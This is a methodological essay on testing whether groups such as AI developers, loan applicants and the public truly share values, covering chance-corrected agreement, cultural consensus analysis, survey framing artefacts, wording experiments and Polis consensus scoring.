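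Groups can differ considerably even when only a small share of the variance lies between them, although people often take a small share as proof that they hardly differ. If two equally large groups are 0.8 standard deviations apart, only 14% of the variance lies between them. The share can also be small because the members of each group disagree so much with one another, and it is zero if developers and applicants are both split 50/50 on a question.

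### How much agreement chance would produce

People who choose at random also agree sometimes. If two people each pick five of 12 values at random, they share 5 × 5/12 ≈ 2.1 values on average. There are 792 ways to pick five values out of 12. Of these, 21 have nothing in common with the other person's five, and 175 have exactly one value in common. The probability of sharing at least two is therefore

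1 − (21 + 175)/792 ≈ 75%.

If developers and users picked their top five values at random, three in four pairs would still share at least two, so reporting that result wouldn't show that the groups agree. Sharing at least four is much stronger evidence of agreement, since random picks produce that much overlap only 4.5% of the time.

The tester can correct for chance agreement as kappa does. If real pairs share 3 of 5 values on average, and chance alone would produce 2.1, the corrected agreement is (3 − 2.1)/(5 − 2.1), or about 31%, on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect agreement.

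Two groups can easily overlap more than random picking would predict, because some values are popular with nearly everybody. Shuffling the group labels gives a more demanding comparison. The tester pools all the answers, deals them at random into groups of 150 and 500, measures how similar these groups are, and repeats this a few thousand times. The result shows how similar the groups would look if a person's role made no difference. If developers and members of the public overlap by 90% and the shuffled groups by 95%, differences between the roles lower the overlap by about 5 points. Without the shuffled figure, a reader might compare the 90% with 100%, which finite samples almost never reach.

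### Cultural consensus analysis

The measures so far compare groups that the tester defined in advance. Anthropologists have a method that starts with individuals and tests whether they all seem to answer from the same set of beliefs. Romney, Weller and Batchelder developed it in *Culture as Consensus* (1986) for fieldwork, where the researcher knows neither the right answers nor which informants are knowledgeable.

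An anthropologist called Boster led Aguaruna informants through gardens of manioc, a root crop, and asked them to name each plant. Those who agreed more with other informants also gave more consistent answers when he asked again, which suggests that they knew more. Romney and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model that can estimate each person's knowledge and the correct answers from the pattern of agreement alone.

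#### From matches to a shared answer key

The tester starts with a table with one row per respondent and one column per question. For each pair of respondents, she calculates the proportion of questions that both answered the same way. The results form an agreement matrix, with one row and one column per respondent.

Some of these matches are luck. In the model, person *i* knows the shared answer with probability Dᵢ and otherwise guesses among *L* options. If Dᵢ is 0.7 and there are five options, the person gives the shared answer with probability 0.7 + 0.3/5 = 0.76. Two people match if both know the answer or if they happen to coincide, so the expected proportion of matches is

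match = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L.

Rearranging this removes the effect of guessing:

DᵢDⱼ = (L × match − 1)/(L − 1).

Suppose three banking supervisors answer a long list of yes/no questions about which lending practices are acceptable. Anna and Ben match on 78% of the questions, Anna and Carla on 70%, and Ben and Carla on 67.5%. After the correction, the three products are 0.56, 0.40 and 0.35. We can then calculate Anna's score without knowing which practices really are acceptable: √(0.56 × 0.40/0.35) = 0.8. The same method gives Ben 0.7 and Carla 0.5.

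With more people, the tester uses factor analysis, which finds the single set of scores that best reproduces the whole matrix. Its *eigenvalues* show how much of the pattern of agreement each successive dimension accounts for. If everyone answers from one shared key, the first eigenvalue is large and the rest are small. Researchers usually require the first to be at least three times the second and check that nobody has a clearly negative score.

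Romney and colleagues assume that one set of answers applies to everybody, that people answer independently of each other, and that each person is equally likely to know the answer to every question. Because people must answer independently, the method doesn't work on answers from a workshop where participants discussed the questions first. If the data don't fit the assumptions, the respondents may not share a culture in this area, or something else may have gone wrong.

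#### Checking for subgroups

A ratio above three to one doesn't rule out a division between developers and applicants. Suppose there are equal numbers of each, and that people match on 80% of yes/no questions with members of their own group but on only 65% with members of the other. After the correction for guessing, these figures become 0.6 and 0.3. The first two eigenvalues are then in the ratio

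(0.6 + 0.3)/(0.6 − 0.3) = 3.

The data just pass, although the groups plainly differ.

Groups of unequal size can produce a much worse error. Suppose there are 500 applicants and 50 developers. Two people in the same group match on 80% of questions, but an applicant and a developer match on only 50%, the rate expected by chance. The ratio is about ten to one because applicants outnumber developers by that much. The analysis would show a strong consensus and make the developers look as if they knew almost nothing about it.

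The tester can guard against this by sampling equal numbers from each group and comparing how often answers match within and between groups. She should also look at the scores on the second dimension. If nearly all the developers are at one end and nearly all the applicants at the other, there are two answer keys. She can also analyse each group separately and see whether the keys match.

#### Why a habit of agreeing looks like consensus

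The correction for guessing assumes that people who don't know an answer are equally likely to choose any option. Many survey respondents instead say yes when they have no opinion. Suppose no respondent has a view about lending, but each says "yes, this is important" 90% of the time. Any two of them give the same answer with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. The correction turns this into 0.64, so each person gets a score of 0.8. The first eigenvalue is then very large, and the respondents appear to share values about lending even though they have no views on it.

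Including opposite statements reveals when people say yes to everything, because the estimated answer key will then list "yes" for both "banks should explain every rejection" and "banks should be free not to explain rejections". It doesn't prevent false matches, since two people who say yes to everything still match on both statements. Making people choose between two attractive options does more to prevent false matches, because they can't say yes to both.

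The method is also difficult to apply to values because its scores show how typical someone's answers are, not how good they are. An informant who calls a manioc plant by an unusual name is probably mistaken, but an applicant who rejects the majority's view of fairness is not ignorant of anything. The model can also estimate the "correct" answers by giving more weight to people with high scores, which for values would mean counting dissenters less because they dissent. A tester should use the method to find out whether one set of answers fits everybody, and ignore its estimate of the correct answers.

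The same caution applies to sample size. Romney and colleagues report good results with as few as four informants in familiar areas of culture. If all developers share certain answers, asking four developers may be enough to find those answers, but it can't show that all developers share them.

### How similar people's general values are

Psychologists have used several of these measures to compare people's general values across countries. They have often found that these values are much closer to consensus than one might expect.

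*Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared ten types of values, such as benevolence (caring for the people close to you), self-direction and power. The study used representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, samples of teachers from 56 nations and samples of students from 54. Respondents rated how important each value was as a guiding principle in their own lives. On average, benevolence came first and power came last in all three sets of samples. In 83% of all the samples, the order of the values had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average order. For the 13 nations, the median rank correlation was 0.91.

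The main exceptions were in Africa, where students had an average correlation of only 0.73 with the worldwide pattern and the black African samples rated conformity highest. This was partly because some samples found the abstract task difficult, but the African countries resembled each other closely, so the difference is unlikely to be just noise.

Schwartz and Bardi correlated national averages, which can agree much more than individual people do. Suppose the shared order accounts for only a quarter of the variation in each person's ratings, and the rest is individual. Two people's ratings then correlate at about 0.25, but the averages of two samples of 200 correlate at about 0.985. Groups can also differ even when their averages correlate highly. Teachers and students in the study had a correlation of 0.93, yet differed significantly on eight of the ten value types. Schwartz and Bardi also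 centred each sample's average to adjust for national differences in scale use, so the results concern only priorities.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used individual answers to address some of these limits. They analysed three datasets, covering 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement on priorities across countries, and rejected the strong claim that culture determines people's values. Conformity was the only value that seemed to distinguish cultures. They also ruled out response style as an explanation.

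*Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) reports that country explains only 2% to 12% of the variation between individuals on average. This is good evidence against the idea that each nation has its own values, but it doesn't show that people agree, because most of the remaining variation is disagreement among people in the same country. For two equally large groups, 12% would also mean a gap of about 0.74 standard deviations between their averages, which is fairly large.

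Hanel, Maio and Manstead measured overlap and found even more similarity. They compared 86,272 people from 60 countries on 22 measures, including values, moral attitudes and trust. The average overlap was 93% across groups defined by gender, age, education, income, religion and country, and 84% for countries alone. But it fell to 6% in the most extreme comparison, which was about whether things like abortion and homosexuality can be justified. People in Pakistan found them least justifiable, and people in the Netherlands and Sweden most.

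Countries' values may also be becoming less similar. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) examined 40 survey questions asked in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, and found that countries had grown further apart on 27 of them. In Australia, the share who thought obedience an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. The spread between countries' answers on whether homosexuality is justifiable more than doubled. Countries can grow further apart and still be similar on most things, so this doesn't contradict the other studies. The largest changes were mostly in judgements about particular acts, such as divorce and euthanasia, rather than in abstract goals.

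### Why people can share general values but not AI trade-offs

These studies make it plausible that developers, users, regulators and affected publics would agree on a list of very general values, but none shows that they do, because the studies compare countries and demographic groups. Agreement on such a list also might not carry over to decisions about AI, for several reasons.

The high correlations come largely from values that are far apart in importance. Nearly everyone puts kindness above power. Schwartz and Bardi suggest this is because societies need cooperation to survive, so they teach people the values that support it. But people designing a lending algorithm have to choose between things like privacy and accuracy, which people may value almost equally, not between kindness and power. Two groups can rank ten values almost identically and still disagree about such a pair.

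People also connect the same value with different behaviour. Hanel and colleagues asked people in Brazil, India and the UK, mostly students, to list situations in which various values mattered, and their examples differed between countries. In a second study, participants could still match examples from other countries to the right values, so they seem to have understood the values similarly. Hanel and colleagues also cite research which found that Turks valued equality as much as other Europeans did but supported gender equality less. By analogy, developers and loan applicants could care equally about fairness, but the developers might think of biased data and the applicants of rude bank staff.

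The question format also affects how much agreement a test finds. *Cross-national agreement on disability weights* reports on a European project in which respondents judged how bad nine stages of disease are. When they used a rating scale, the disease accounted for 65% of the variation in their answers. Country, including countries' different views of particular diseases, accounted for about 2%. In a person trade-off, respondents say how many patients with one condition they would have to help to do as much good as helping a given number with another. In that format, the disease accounted for only 37% of the variation and country for about 11%. Unexplained variation also rose, so some of the lost agreement may be confusion over a difficult task. But the results suggest that a tester who uses only ratings will find more agreement than one who asks people to choose whom to help.

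Small differences in many attitudes can also add up to a large difference in a decision. *Leavers and Remainers after the Brexit referendum* reports a survey of 1,506 people in which the two camps overlapped by 90% on average across a range of important variables. Even on prejudice against immigrants, they overlapped by more than half. Yet they had voted in opposite ways on whether the UK should leave the European Union, so reporting only the 90% figure would have hidden the disagreement that mattered most politically.

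Groups may still agree about AI trade-offs. Practitioners and the public mostly made the same choices in the survey by Jakesch and colleagues. But evidence about general values can't replace evidence about the trade-offs themselves.

### Four possible outcomes

The tester can now sort each row of the template into one of four outcomes. The examples below use 500 applicants, 150 developers, an 80% threshold, a 10-point margin and 90% intervals.

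| Outcome | Rule | Example | What the tester can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Every difference between groups has an interval inside the margin, and every group's interval is above the threshold | 85% of applicants and 88% of developers agree. The difference is between −2 and 8 points | The groups share this answer, at this level |
| Similar but split | Every difference has an interval inside the margin, but at least one group's interval is below the threshold | 60% and 62% agree. The difference is between −5 and 9 points, and neither group can plausibly reach 80% | A person's role hardly affects the answer, but there is no consensus to appeal to |
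| Different | At least one difference has an interval entirely outside the margin | 82% and 40% agree. The difference is between 35 and 49 points | The groups don't share this answer |
| Undecided | Anything else | 85% and 80% agree. The difference is between −1 and 11 points | Neither agreement nor disagreement. More data may settle it |

Two groups can fall into the "different" row even when both strongly support the same answer, as groups at 82% and 98% would with large enough samples.

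"Undecided" will be a common result for regulators and developers, because their samples are usually small. The tester should report the result as "undecided" rather than write that she "found no evidence of disagreement", which readers will take to mean that the groups agree.

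## Testing whether the inquiry produced the agreement

A tester can calculate agreement correctly and still be wrong about whether groups share values, because the questions may have produced the answers. If 85% of applicants and 88% of developers say that a lending algorithm should "respect people", the two groups converge by the standard of the last section. But we learn little about either group, because hardly anyone would say that it shouldn't. Their agreement is a *framing artefact*, meaning agreement or disagreement that comes from the wording, format, choice of items or analysis.

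### Questions that leave little room to disagree

Survey answers can only show agreement on values that the questionnaire mentions. Jakesch and colleagues took most of their 12 values from published ethics guidelines, so their survey can't reveal a value that the guidelines omit.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center poll in which about 8 in 10 US adults wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers in its approach to AI. The nearest category in Jobin and colleagues' review of guidelines is probably solidarity, which appeared in only 6 of 84 documents. A tester who drew her list of values from those guidelines might find that developers and the public agree on the top ones, and never learn that the list omitted one group's main concern.

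A survey can also produce agreement by leaving out a possible answer. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults about AI that can feel and perceive. Both groups gave a median of 2050 for the year in which such AI would be 50% likely to exist, but the question did not allow the answer "never". When asked separately for the chance that such AI would never exist, the public gave a median of 25% and the researchers 10%. These questions were about expectations, but a question about values could hide a difference in the same way.

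Some statements are too vague for anyone to oppose. A quick check is to ask who would defend the opposite. In the European survey results reprinted by the Centre for the Governance of AI, 86% of Austrians agreed that AI and robots should be carefully managed. Nobody campaigns for managing them carelessly, and someone who wants a ban can agree with the statement, as can someone who wants a voluntary code.

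Dreksler and colleagues also asked whether developers should begin implementing safeguards now, without specifying the risks or who faced them. Majorities of both groups agreed (85% of the public and 68% of researchers). The groups split on whether developers should never build AI with subjective experience. More of the public agreed than disagreed (41% against 31%), while researchers disagreed by 59% to 17%. The gap in agreement grew only from 17 to 24 points, so most of the difference between the groups was already visible in the responses to the vague item, even though both groups were on the same side of it.

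### What large majorities on priorities establish

The AP-NORC poll interviewed 2,140 adults in September 2026. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), only about half gave that much importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Respondents therefore didn't call everything important, and the poll is good evidence that most Americans in both parties endorse human control over AI.

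Like any rating, the poll doesn't show how people would rank human control or what they would give up for it. An applicant who wants a person to control lending decisions may change her mind if it means waiting three weeks for a loan.

The majority could also include people who want quite different things. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* covers attitudes to AI in decisions on loans, hiring, college admission, parole and priority for medical procedures. Fewer than one in ten people would let AI make the final decision unsupervised, and between 45% and 54% wanted no AI in these decisions at all. Many of the rest presumably accept it under supervision. Both groups can say that human control is very important and still disagree about whether a bank may use a lending algorithm.

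Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans prioritise innovation, but that does not make it a consensus either. If only about half of each party does so, each party is divided. The poll also compares parties, not stakeholder groups.

Agreement can persist when a question mentions a downside. In a survey of 1,741 registered voters, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that voters still chose rules over speed when the question included the risk that the US might lose its lead in AI. But this downside was only a possibility, and it would affect the country rather than the respondent personally.

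### Answers that come from habit, manners or guesswork

A habit of saying yes can look like consensus. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tested for this habit in experiments that gave random halves of a sample different versions of a question (*Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, 1981). One half heard that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and the other half heard the reverse. Close to 60% agreed in each half. Since the halves were random, some people must have been willing to agree with either statement.

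However, agreeing with two statements that sound opposed doesn't prove that people agree out of habit. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 69.5% of Americans thought using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% thought it would have valuable ones. If the same people answered both questions, at least 21% agreed with both, which is sensible because AI could do both. Only 39.7% agreed that it would let humans control nature in ways they shouldn't, so respondents weren't agreeing with everything.

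People also give answers that make them look good. A developer whose employer has just published a fairness policy is unlikely to tell an interviewer that he finds fairness a nuisance. Every group knows which answer is respectable, so the groups can all give it without sharing the value. An anonymous online questionnaire helps, but a *list experiment* gives more protection. Half of the developers report only how many of four harmless statements they agree with, and the other half do the same for those four plus "Fairness rules mostly get in the way of good products". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% agree with the extra statement, though no individual has revealed his answer to it. The method needs large samples, because with 75 developers in each half and a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error would be about 32 percentage points.

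Other respondents have no opinion until someone asks for one. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that the public's attitudes are often less organised by ideology than those of elites, as *Conditional Values* (2026) notes. In data from repeated interviews with the same Americans, he found that many changed sides on some issues as if at random. He inferred that they had no real attitude and made up an answer each time. Critics replied that vague questions also make answers unstable, so his figures may exaggerate the problem. But Schuman and Presser found that about three in ten people would give an opinion on a bill that hardly anyone had heard of, and a bank's choice between equal treatment and equal impact is just as unfamiliar to many people.

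Random guessing makes groups look more alike than they are. Suppose 80% of applicants and 40% of developers would favour equal impact if they had thought about it, but half of each group answers yes or no at random. The observed shares would be 65% and 45%, so the gap would be 20 points instead of 40, and if everybody guessed there would be no gap.

### Middle options and what they hide

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five US surveys for Our World in Data. He included only surveys that recruited people at random. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option. In Quinnipiac's, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm.

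The positive share therefore ranged from 9% to 34%, while the negative share barely changed. Among respondents who took a side, 85% were negative in Pew's survey and 62% in Quinnipiac's. The middle option alone probably doesn't explain this difference, since Schuman and Presser found that adding one usually draws 10 to 20% of respondents but leaves the ratio between the two sides much the same. "Concerned" is also a milder word than "harm", and people can be concerned about a technology they expect to do good. The surveys also differed in date and method, so this comparison is not an experiment.

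In all five surveys, more people were negative about AI than positive, even though the wording varied considerably. The title slightly overstates this finding. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 64% expected AI to do more harm than good in education and 27% the opposite, but on health care people split 45% to 43%. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that 42% of voters expected AI to be more helpful and 39% more harmful. So the evidence supports the claim that more Americans are negative than positive about AI in general, but not about every use of it or every question about its future.

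Pew's results by party also show why the middle option matters for claims of consensus. Among Democrats, 56% were more concerned than excited, compared with 49% of Republicans, and only about one in ten in each party were more excited. Both levels of concern are far below an 80% threshold, even though a headline could say that the parties share a worry about AI.

*Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reports even more people in the middle. It describes a 2026 survey of nearly 14,000 people in the US, the UK and seven other European countries. When asked about AI's merits, 45% of respondents in Hungary and Italy, 44% in France, 43% in Poland and 41% in Germany were neutral or didn't know. A tester who kept only people with a definite opinion would discard more than four in ten respondents in each of these countries.

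Those figures also combine people who have no view with people who think AI's benefits and harms cancel out. The questionnaire for Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) avoids this by listing "equally positive and negative" and "not sure" as separate answers.

The results are very different when respondents have to choose. YouGov's *Where do Europeans stand on artificial intelligence* reports that majorities of 55% to 73% in seven EU countries, including France, Germany, Italy and Poland, considered effective regulation more important than encouraging development. Dessewffy's explanation is that people can want rules for a technology before they have decided what they think of it. That is plausible, but some respondents may also have picked a side only because the question offered two options. Comparing separate surveys can't show which explanation is right, because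 they asked about different things.

Forcing a choice also hides mixed feelings. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, by Lau and Nugroho, describes a late 2025 test of draft questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the UK. Many resisted having to say whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried, and one Indian participant said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. Gallup switched to a yes/no question for each feeling. This format records mixed feelings, but it gives people who say yes to everything more chances to do so.

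### Coding that merges distinct answers

Open questions avoid closed lists and forced choices, but the tester then has to sort the answers, and she can create consensus in doing so. Imagine that she asks what a good lending algorithm must do and gets these results:

| Answer | Applicants | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the same rule to everyone | 35% | 60% |
| Give equally creditworthy people an equal chance | 40% | 15% |
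| Either answer, coded as "fairness" | 75% | 75% |

The groups are identical when both answers share one code, but 25 points apart on each answer when the answers are coded separately. Any broad label can hide a difference in this way, including "truthfulness" in the PRISM answers and "transparency" in the guidelines.

Splitting codes too finely has the opposite effect, because differences in vocabulary then look like differences in values. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) condensed more than 12,000 responses from Americans into 20 dominant metaphors for AI. With only five categories, the same responses would probably have shown more agreement.

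### How framing creates disagreement

In May 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether they would favour a new data centre in their community, and 49% said yes, 40% said no and 11% weren't sure. That summer, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reported that only 14% of adults supported one in their area, while 61% opposed it and 25% chose "neither". The surveys sampled different populations, and only Annenberg's offered a middle answer. Opposition was also rising at the time, though Annenberg's spring survey had already found 49% opposed and only 21% supportive. If the first survey had covered developers and the second the public, the gap between the results could have been mistaken for a disagreement between the two groups.

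Two groups can also answer the same question with different things in mind. *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution*, by the advocacy group Climate Power (2026), found that opponents of data centres outnumbered supporters by 16 points if the centres ran on fossil fuels, but supporters led by 25 points if they ran on clean energy. With 5,428 respondents, chance can't explain this 41-point swing. Developers who picture a solar-powered data centre and residents who picture a gas-powered one could therefore give opposite answers even if they share the same values.

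A smaller study suggests that this also happens with the word "AI". For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven asked 500 US adults whether they agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, then used an AI interviewer to find out what they had been thinking of. Among those who considered only effects on individuals, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who also considered effects on society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

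If 80% of developers but 20% of the public thought just about individual effects, these figures would give 56% agreement among developers and 37% among the public. The question would produce this 19-point gap even if developers and members of the public with the same effects in mind always answered alike. But the study can't show that what people had in mind caused their answers. Those who already disliked AI may have been more likely to mention its effects on society, especially since the interviewer asked what they had in mind after they had answered. Second Raven also promotes the interviewing method it used.

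Guessing can also create a gap if only one group guesses. Suppose 90% of both developers and applicants would favour a rule if they understood the question, but half of the applicants don't understand it and answer yes or no at random. The tester will find 90% support among developers and 70% among applicants.

### Experiments on the wording of AI questions

Randomly assigning people to different framings shows the effect of the framing, because the groups then differ only by chance. Recent experiments on AI suggest that changing a few words often has less effect than giving people new information.

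Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked Americans about AI before and after they read seven or eight pages about it. Some participants read that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Other versions varied the wording in the same way for recommendation systems. The questions covered responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and the overall effect on society. The human-like language made no substantial difference to the answers.

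The experiment is reasonable evidence that the immediate effect is small, because with 366 people in the human-like conditions and 352 in the plain ones, it could estimate a difference on any one measure to within about 0.15 standard deviations. The method could also detect a change, since the views of a further 97 people shifted substantially after they read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. However, Hou and colleagues excluded people who failed a reading test after the text. Of the 200 people assigned to each version about language models, they excluded 38 who had read the plain version and 25 who had read the human-like one, so the remaining groups may no longer be quite comparable.

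Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans, who read either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic, lowered their support for regulation and raised their support for subsidies. Background information that testers give before a question, such as a paragraph about how AI saves energy, can therefore change the support for regulation they measure.

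An older experiment by the Centre for the Governance of AI changed only the name of the technology. It asked 2,000 people whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots", assigned at random, should be carefully managed, and found no significant difference. The average for "robots" was 0.09 points lower than for "AI", with a standard error of 0.05, so the 90% interval runs from about −0.17 to −0.01. With a margin of 0.2 points, the two wordings are equivalent. But nearly everyone agrees that AI needs careful management, so there was little room for any wording to make a difference.

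None of these experiments compared stakeholder groups, so they can't show whether a frame affects developers and the public differently. *UK Compass* gives a political example of a frame that affects groups differently. It found that only one of the frames tested, presenting AI regulation as reining in the power of billionaires, bridged the divide between supporters of the Greens and of Reform. A tester would report agreement after using only that frame, but a split after using any of the others.

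### Tests to run, in order

1. *Ask for free lists first.* Before respondents see any list of values, they write down what matters to them in a lending algorithm. The tester then adds whatever comes up often in any group to the closed list, even if only applicants mention it. Pew's questionnaire similarly asks what type of AI first comes to mind before most of its closed questions, which would reveal whether two groups have different things in mind.

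2. *Randomly assign the wording within each group.* If a tester gives developers one version and applicants another, she can't separate the effect of wording from that of role. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports 67% support for a pause, from a question that began "Some experts have proposed". Half of each group could receive the question without those words. The order of questions needs the same treatment. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people whether AI would affect them personally, and whether for better or worse, just before they chose between regulations. Thinking about harm to themselves may have made some people favour safety. Giving half the sample the choices first would show whether it did.

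3. *Include reversed and opposed items.* Half of each group considers "Banks should have to explain every rejection" and the other half "Banks should be free not to explain rejections". If 80% agree with the first and 50% with the second, the true support for explanations is uncertain, because the second result suggests only 50%. Items should also cover both moderate and extreme positions. In the study by Dreksler and colleagues, 66% of the public but only 41% of researchers agreed that governments should regulate AI with subjective experience immediately. When the statement was that they should never regulate it, 70% of the public and 78% of researchers disagreed. The public seems keener on regulation in the first case, and the researchers in the second.

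4. *Have people who expect opposite results write the items.* One team expects developers and applicants to agree and the other expects them not to. Each writes half the questions, and each can object to a question that it thinks unfair. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) shows why this is useful. ITIF, a think tank, attacked a poll on AI by Blue Rose Research because its last slide looked for rhetoric that "increases support for Democrats". That purpose doesn't prove that the answers are wrong, and a critic may have an agenda too. If items from both teams give the same result, a reader doesn't have to trust either of them. Software that picks statements for their broad appeal makes this check harder, since it tends to leave out the items on which groups would disagree.

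5. *Analyse the data under every defensible coding.* With two ways to code "fairness", two ways to treat "not sure" and two ways to weight the sample, the tester has eight analyses. She reports all eight and says in how many the groups converge. Such choices matter in practice, as the treatment of "not sure" did for the gap between Pew's experts and the public on control over AI. The analyses aren't votes, however. If the groups converge only when equal treatment and equal impact share a code, the tester should say that they agree on the word.

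6. *Register the plan in advance.* After the free lists and pilot interviews, but before the main survey, the tester publishes the wordings, codings and comparisons she will use, together with her completed template. She can still explore the data afterwards if she labels the results as exploratory. Registration won't improve a bad question, however. A registered survey that asks only whether fairness is important will still find that it is.

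### A worked example of group and wording

A tester has samples of 500 applicants and 150 developers. She randomly gives half of each group a question about importance, and the other half a question with a cost:

| Question | Applicants | Developers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it important that the lending algorithm is fair? | 85% | 83% | 2 points |
| Should the bank make it fairer if it becomes five points less accurate? | 62% | 38% | 24 points |

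Adding a cost lowers support by 23 points among applicants and by 45 points among developers. The 22-point difference between these drops is the *interaction* of group and wording, and it equals the amount by which the gap grew. If the interaction were zero, the cost would have lowered support equally in both groups, and the gap would have stayed at 2 points.

The tester might notice that the 2-point gap is not statistically significant while the 24-point gap is, and conclude that the wording changed the gap. That isn't a valid test, because one result can fall just short of significance and the other just reach it. She has to test the interaction itself. Its standard error combines the uncertainty of all four percentages:

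√(0.85 × 0.15/250 + 0.62 × 0.38/250 + 0.83 × 0.17/75 + 0.38 × 0.62/75) ≈ 0.080.

The interaction is about 2.7 times its standard error (p ≈ 0.006), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But its size is very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 38 points), mainly because there are so few developers.

She can get the same result from a regression:

answer = a + b × developer + c × cost + d × developer × cost + error.

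Here *a* is 0.85, *b* is −0.02, *c* is −0.23 and the interaction, *d*, is −0.22. Adding all four gives 0.38, the developers' support when there is a cost. This form makes it easy to add a third wording or other characteristics, such as gender.

Whether the interaction is significant depends on the choice of model. Many researchers would use logistic regression, which compares odds (the share who agree divided by the share who don't). The cost divides the applicants' odds by about 3.5 and the developers' by about 8, a factor 2.3 times as large. But the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.96 to 5.5, and the interaction is no longer significant in the same data (p ≈ 0.06). Percentage points suit this claim better, because it is about how many people in each group would accept the cost, but the tester should have said so in her registered plan.

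The first question tests endorsement and the second tests a trade-off, so neither gives the "real" gap. But if the tester had asked only the first, she could not have known that the groups would make different decisions about the algorithm.

### The objection that every question is framed

One could object that these tests only replace one frame with another. A question that states what must be given up is no more neutral than one that doesn't. Mentioning a loss of five points of accuracy makes fairness seem to require a large sacrifice, while mentioning "rejecting creditworthy people" makes accuracy look cruel. If no wording is neutral, it seems that nobody can find out what people really value.

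Testers can draw conclusions without knowing the true percentage, which, as the objection rightly says, no wording gives. Nobody can say whether 9% or 34% of Americans are "really" positive about AI, but in all five surveys Roser compared, more people were negative than positive. Similarly, if developers and applicants differ by less than 10 points whether the question says "allow" or "forbid", whether it puts fairness first or last, and whichever of the two teams it comes from, the wording is unlikely to explain their similarity.

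The tester has to decide which changes of frame are reasonable. "Should banks be allowed to use this algorithm?" and "Should the law forbid banks to use this algorithm?" are about the same decision, so a conclusion that depends on which wording she used is fragile. In a classic experiment on speeches against democracy, the share of people who would "not allow" them was about 20 percentage points higher than the share who would "forbid" them. Changing a data centre's power supply from gas to solar, however, changes what people are judging. People who then change their answers may be entirely consistent, and the tester should report both results instead of averaging them.

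Some claims will hold only in a narrower form. Supporters of the Greens and of Reform may agree about the power of billionaires without agreeing about AI regulation, so a minister citing their support would have to say which of the two she meant. A result that holds under every wording can still be wrong if all the wordings share a fault. For example, asking applicants twenty versions of a question about fairness would not reveal that they care more about being able to speak to a person.

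## Judging processes designed to find consensus

Some processes are designed to find something all participants can accept, as well as to gather their views. AI companies have used them to collect rules for their models, but the results aren't necessarily proof that people share values.

Suppose a process designed to find consensus produces ten rules for lending algorithms that developers, loan officers, supervisors and applicants all support. The process may have *revealed* that the groups already agreed on most things. It may have *selected* ten rules they all supported from 200 proposals, most of which divided them. Or it may have *created* the agreement by changing people's minds. The rules would look the same in each case, so a tester has to examine how the process produced them.

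### How Polis scores agreement

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes open-source software of the same name, which many later projects have used. Organisers ask an open question and usually supply a few "seed" statements, so that the first participants have something to vote on. Participants see one statement at a time, vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass", and can add statements of their own, but can't reply to each other. The software drops anyone who has cast fewer than seven votes and places everyone else on a two-dimensional map, where people who voted alike are close together. It then divides them into two to five opinion groups.

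Each statement gets a score for "group-aware consensus". The software estimates the share of each group that agrees as

(1 + agree votes) / (2 + all votes)

and multiplies the estimates for all the groups. The added 1 and 2 keep statements with few votes close to one half, so three "agree" votes out of three don't count as unanimous support.

Suppose everyone in two groups of 100 people votes on a statement. If 90 people in one group and 30 in the other agree, the score is 91/102 × 31/102 ≈ 0.27. If 60 people in each group agree, the score is 61/102 × 61/102 ≈ 0.36. Average support is 60% in both cases, but multiplying the two groups' figures lowers the score of a statement that one group mostly rejects.

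The score can still mislead. If 85% of every group agrees, a statement scores about 0.72 with two groups but only 0.44 with five, so scores aren't comparable between conversations with different numbers of groups. A score of 0.72 can also mean that 99% of one group and 73% of the other agree, and 73% is below the template's 80% threshold. The tester should therefore also report the share of each group that agrees.

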